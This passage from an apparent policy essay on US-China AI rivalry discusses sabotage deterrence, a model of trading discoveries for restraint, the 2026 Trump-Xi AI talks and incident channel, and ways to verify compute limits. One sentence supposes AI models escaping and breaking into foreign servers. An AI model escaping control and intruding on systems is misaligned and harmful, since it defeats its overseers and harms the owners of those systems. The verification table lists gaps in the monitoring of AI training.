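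Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would work. *Against racing to AGI* objects that sabotage could escalate, that it would probably slow a project without ending it, and that the arrangement would become unstable if projects became harder to disrupt. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless, though they think either might take the risk if the other's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. They cite critics including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who wrote *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who set out changes the scheme would need to deter anyone.

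History is not very encouraging either. *Superintelligence Strategy* mentions that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It decided not to, although it was far stronger than China and knew what a bomb could do. China tested its first bomb in 1964. A government trying to cripple a rival's AI programme today would have to act on much less certain evidence against a much stronger rival.

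### Trading discoveries for restraint

A laggard that is not frightened of AI might still give up part of the race in return for something else. *The IAEA Solution*, a 2022 draft by Stafford and Trager, models such a trade. One state leads another by some number of discoveries. In each round, each state chooses whether to fund research, which may produce a discovery but may also cause an accident that harms both. At some unknown point, a discovery turns out to be "transformative AI". The state that makes it gains a lasting advantage, and the other suffers a lasting loss.

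Under the pact, the laggard stops its own research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. While the pact holds, the leader is sure to reach transformative AI first, and the laggard receives tested technology for free. Both suffer fewer accidents because only the leader is experimenting. If either side breaks the pact, both go back to following their own interests, which usually means racing.

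In the paper's main example, the pact works at only one gap:

| Gap | Leader | Laggard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 discovery | Would share | Would rather race | Race |
| 2 discoveries | Would share | Would stop | Pact |
| 3 or more | Would rather not share | Would stop | Race |

A laggard that is close behind the leader has too good a chance of winning to accept a deal to drop out of the race. A laggard that is far behind would gladly accept, but the leader has little to fear from it and so won't offer one. A deal is therefore possible only when the gap is neither too small nor too large, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect. The effect depends on the everyday benefits of AI being moderately large. If they are small, a distant laggard may drop out without a deal, and if they are very large, no gap allows one.

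Higher stakes can make this pact easier to reach. When the laggard's loss from coming second fell from 4 to 1 in the model, and the leader's risk fell equally, the leader refused to share at any gap because it no longer feared losing enough. Belief in the prize makes most races worse, but here it gives the leader a reason to bargain.

The leader could offer money instead of technology, but the laggard might not trust it to keep paying. A laggard that does no research and receives no technology falls further behind, until it is no longer a threat and the leader can stop paying. If the laggard foresees this, it will reject the deal. Sharing technology preserves the laggard's ability to race again, and therefore its bargaining power. The pact can sometimes survive secret cheating too, if accidents are very harmful or transformative AI is far off, because the laggard then gains too little from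 secret research.

The paper's historical case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union first drafted a simple ban on spreading nuclear weapons. Countries without nuclear weapons objected, and the final text promised these countries help with civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons but only nine have, though alliances and security guarantees also explain the low number. Some research suggests that civilian help makes a country more likely to seek a bomb.

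A similar pact over AI would be harder to reach. In the model, both sides agree about the stakes, and the laggard accepts that the leader will get transformative AI first. Beijing could accept that only if it thought coming second was tolerable, whereas the treaty's signatories gave up a weapon that five countries already had. The United States also has less to offer than the model's leader, because Chinese developers already copy much of what American companies do. Since 2022, American policy has mostly withheld technology without offering any in return for restraint.

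### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The US and Chinese governments held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and then none for more than two years, a gap Xiao (2026) complained about in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the Geneva meeting a mismatch because Washington sent technical experts, while Beijing's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China saw the talks largely as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier talks on climate, while the Americans saw them as a way to manage a security risk.

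Trump and Xi agreed to restart official talks on AI when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, according to *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) from Xinhua, China's state news agency. Before the September summit, both countries signed the Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies at a G20 ministers' meeting, according to Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety*.

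At the September summit in Washington, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The White House said that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported. But the two official texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) use different terms. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council used "AI" throughout.

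The difference in wording hardly matters for a hotline. But if the two governments later negotiated a limit on "super intelligence", they would first have to agree on whether the term meant every chatbot or only systems far beyond human ability.

The incident channel could be useful even to governments that think superintelligence is a fantasy. In a text published by Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, the speaker warns that a rival could mistake a cyber incident involving AI for deliberate escalation. If an American company's models escaped again and broke into Chinese servers, the US government could use the channel to explain what had happened before the Chinese government decided it was under attack.

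Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, days after Washington announced its new rule on rented chips. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Bessent also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

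In Xinhua's account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi asks both countries to guard against AI's security risks and keep it under human control, but he does not mention military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. Beijing may well have agreed to what Bessent described, but a promise that only one side has stated in public is easier for the other to deny later.

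Trump's position on wider rules was also discouraging. Earlier in November he had said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). But on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). That opposition leaves room for hotlines and promises between two presidents, but very little for a treaty that limits what companies may build.

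The understandings also depend heavily on Trump and Xi personally. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) quotes Trump as telling Xi that the countries would never have a problem as long as the two of them were in charge. A limit on AI would have to outlast their time in office. They are next due to meet in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

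### How an American slowdown looks from China

Chinese officials may suspect that an American proposal to slow down is meant to hold China back. In July, Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought the Trump administration had sought AI talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining an advantage. They pointed to the AI partnerships that China had just formed with 28 countries. They expected Washington to tighten its controls anyway, which they thought would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency.

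These commentators were discussing talks, but a proposal to slow down would invite the same interpretation, especially if it came with new chip controls. State media have reasons to present American diplomacy as weakness, so their commentary is imperfect evidence of what officials think in private.

Others in China are more welcoming. An expert quoted in China Daily, a state newspaper, called cooperation on shared risks "responsible self-protection" rather than a concession. According to ThePrint, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment said the Chinese side had expressed concern about whether America regulates its most advanced models enough. Anyone with that concern should welcome a slowdown by American companies.

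Beijing's reaction will probably depend on which countries the limit applies to. If Congress made American companies wait before using each new model, only Americans would slow down, so it would be hard to call the rule containment of China. If Washington demanded the same wait from China while restricting its chips, the accusation of containment would be much more believable. A shared cap on how capable models may be is easier to defend, because American companies would reach it first.

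Unofficial meetings can help each side learn what the other means. Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* describes Chinese and American experts comparing their understanding of the term "loss of control" and working through crisis scenarios. Such meetings build common knowledge among the experts who attend, but those experts still have to inform presidents and ministers.

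### Checking conduct instead of beliefs

A government can't inspect its rival's beliefs, but it can inspect some of its data centres. Amodei's September plan makes coordination with authoritarian governments depend on such checks. Proposed methods include:

| Method | What it could show | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power use | Very large data centres | What the chips inside are doing |
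| Chip inventories and location checks | Large numbers of chips moving to one site | Smuggled chips and secret production |
| Monitoring features built into chips | Whether many chips are training one model | Older chips and chips that someone has altered |
| Outside auditors | How a company trains and uses its models | Sites that the company does not declare |
| Whistleblowers | Secret projects | Projects that very few people know about |

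Even imperfect inspections could make a pact worthwhile. Suppose Washington sees only a 5% chance that Beijing would comply if nobody checked. Under the payoffs in *The Manhattan Trap*, Washington would race, because restraint requires an 11% chance of compliance. If inspectors could deter one would-be cheat in ten, the chance would rise to 14.5%, and Washington would do better to hold back. But if Washington saw less danger in a race, and valued mutual restraint at only 3 instead of 10, it would need a 50% chance of compliance. Inspectors would then have to deter nearly half of would-be cheats. Verification can therefore make up for a lack of trust, but a government that sees less danger in a race needs stricter inspections.

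*The Manhattan Trap* draws on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because monitoring thorough enough to prove compliance may also expose a country's military secrets. An inspector who could confirm what a data centre was training might also learn how to steal the model or disable the site. Deterrence by sabotage conflicts with such inspections because it gives states a reason to hide the sites that a treaty would open.

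Katzke and Futerman think the problem is manageable for superintelligence. They expect a project to need enormous data centres that satellites can see, though they acknowledge that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, could make it harder to spot. They also suggest keeping the chips that train such models away from those that run military systems. They are more pessimistic about controlling AI in general, because its military and civilian uses look alike and it is becoming part of the whole economy. This distinction between superintelligence and general AI is hard to maintain in late 2026, because the companies closest to superintelligence are building it out of commercial models. Inspectors would have to decide when an ordinary product had become a forbidden project.

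Some promises are much easier to check than others. A limit on the size of training runs is relatively easy to check because large runs leave physical traces, at least while they need large data centres. Breaking a rule against using a new model to build its successor would leave few traces, because researchers could do it on computers they already own, and only someone inside the company would be likely to notice. The understanding on military AI may be the hardest to verify, since a missile looks the same from outside whether a person or a program chose the target.
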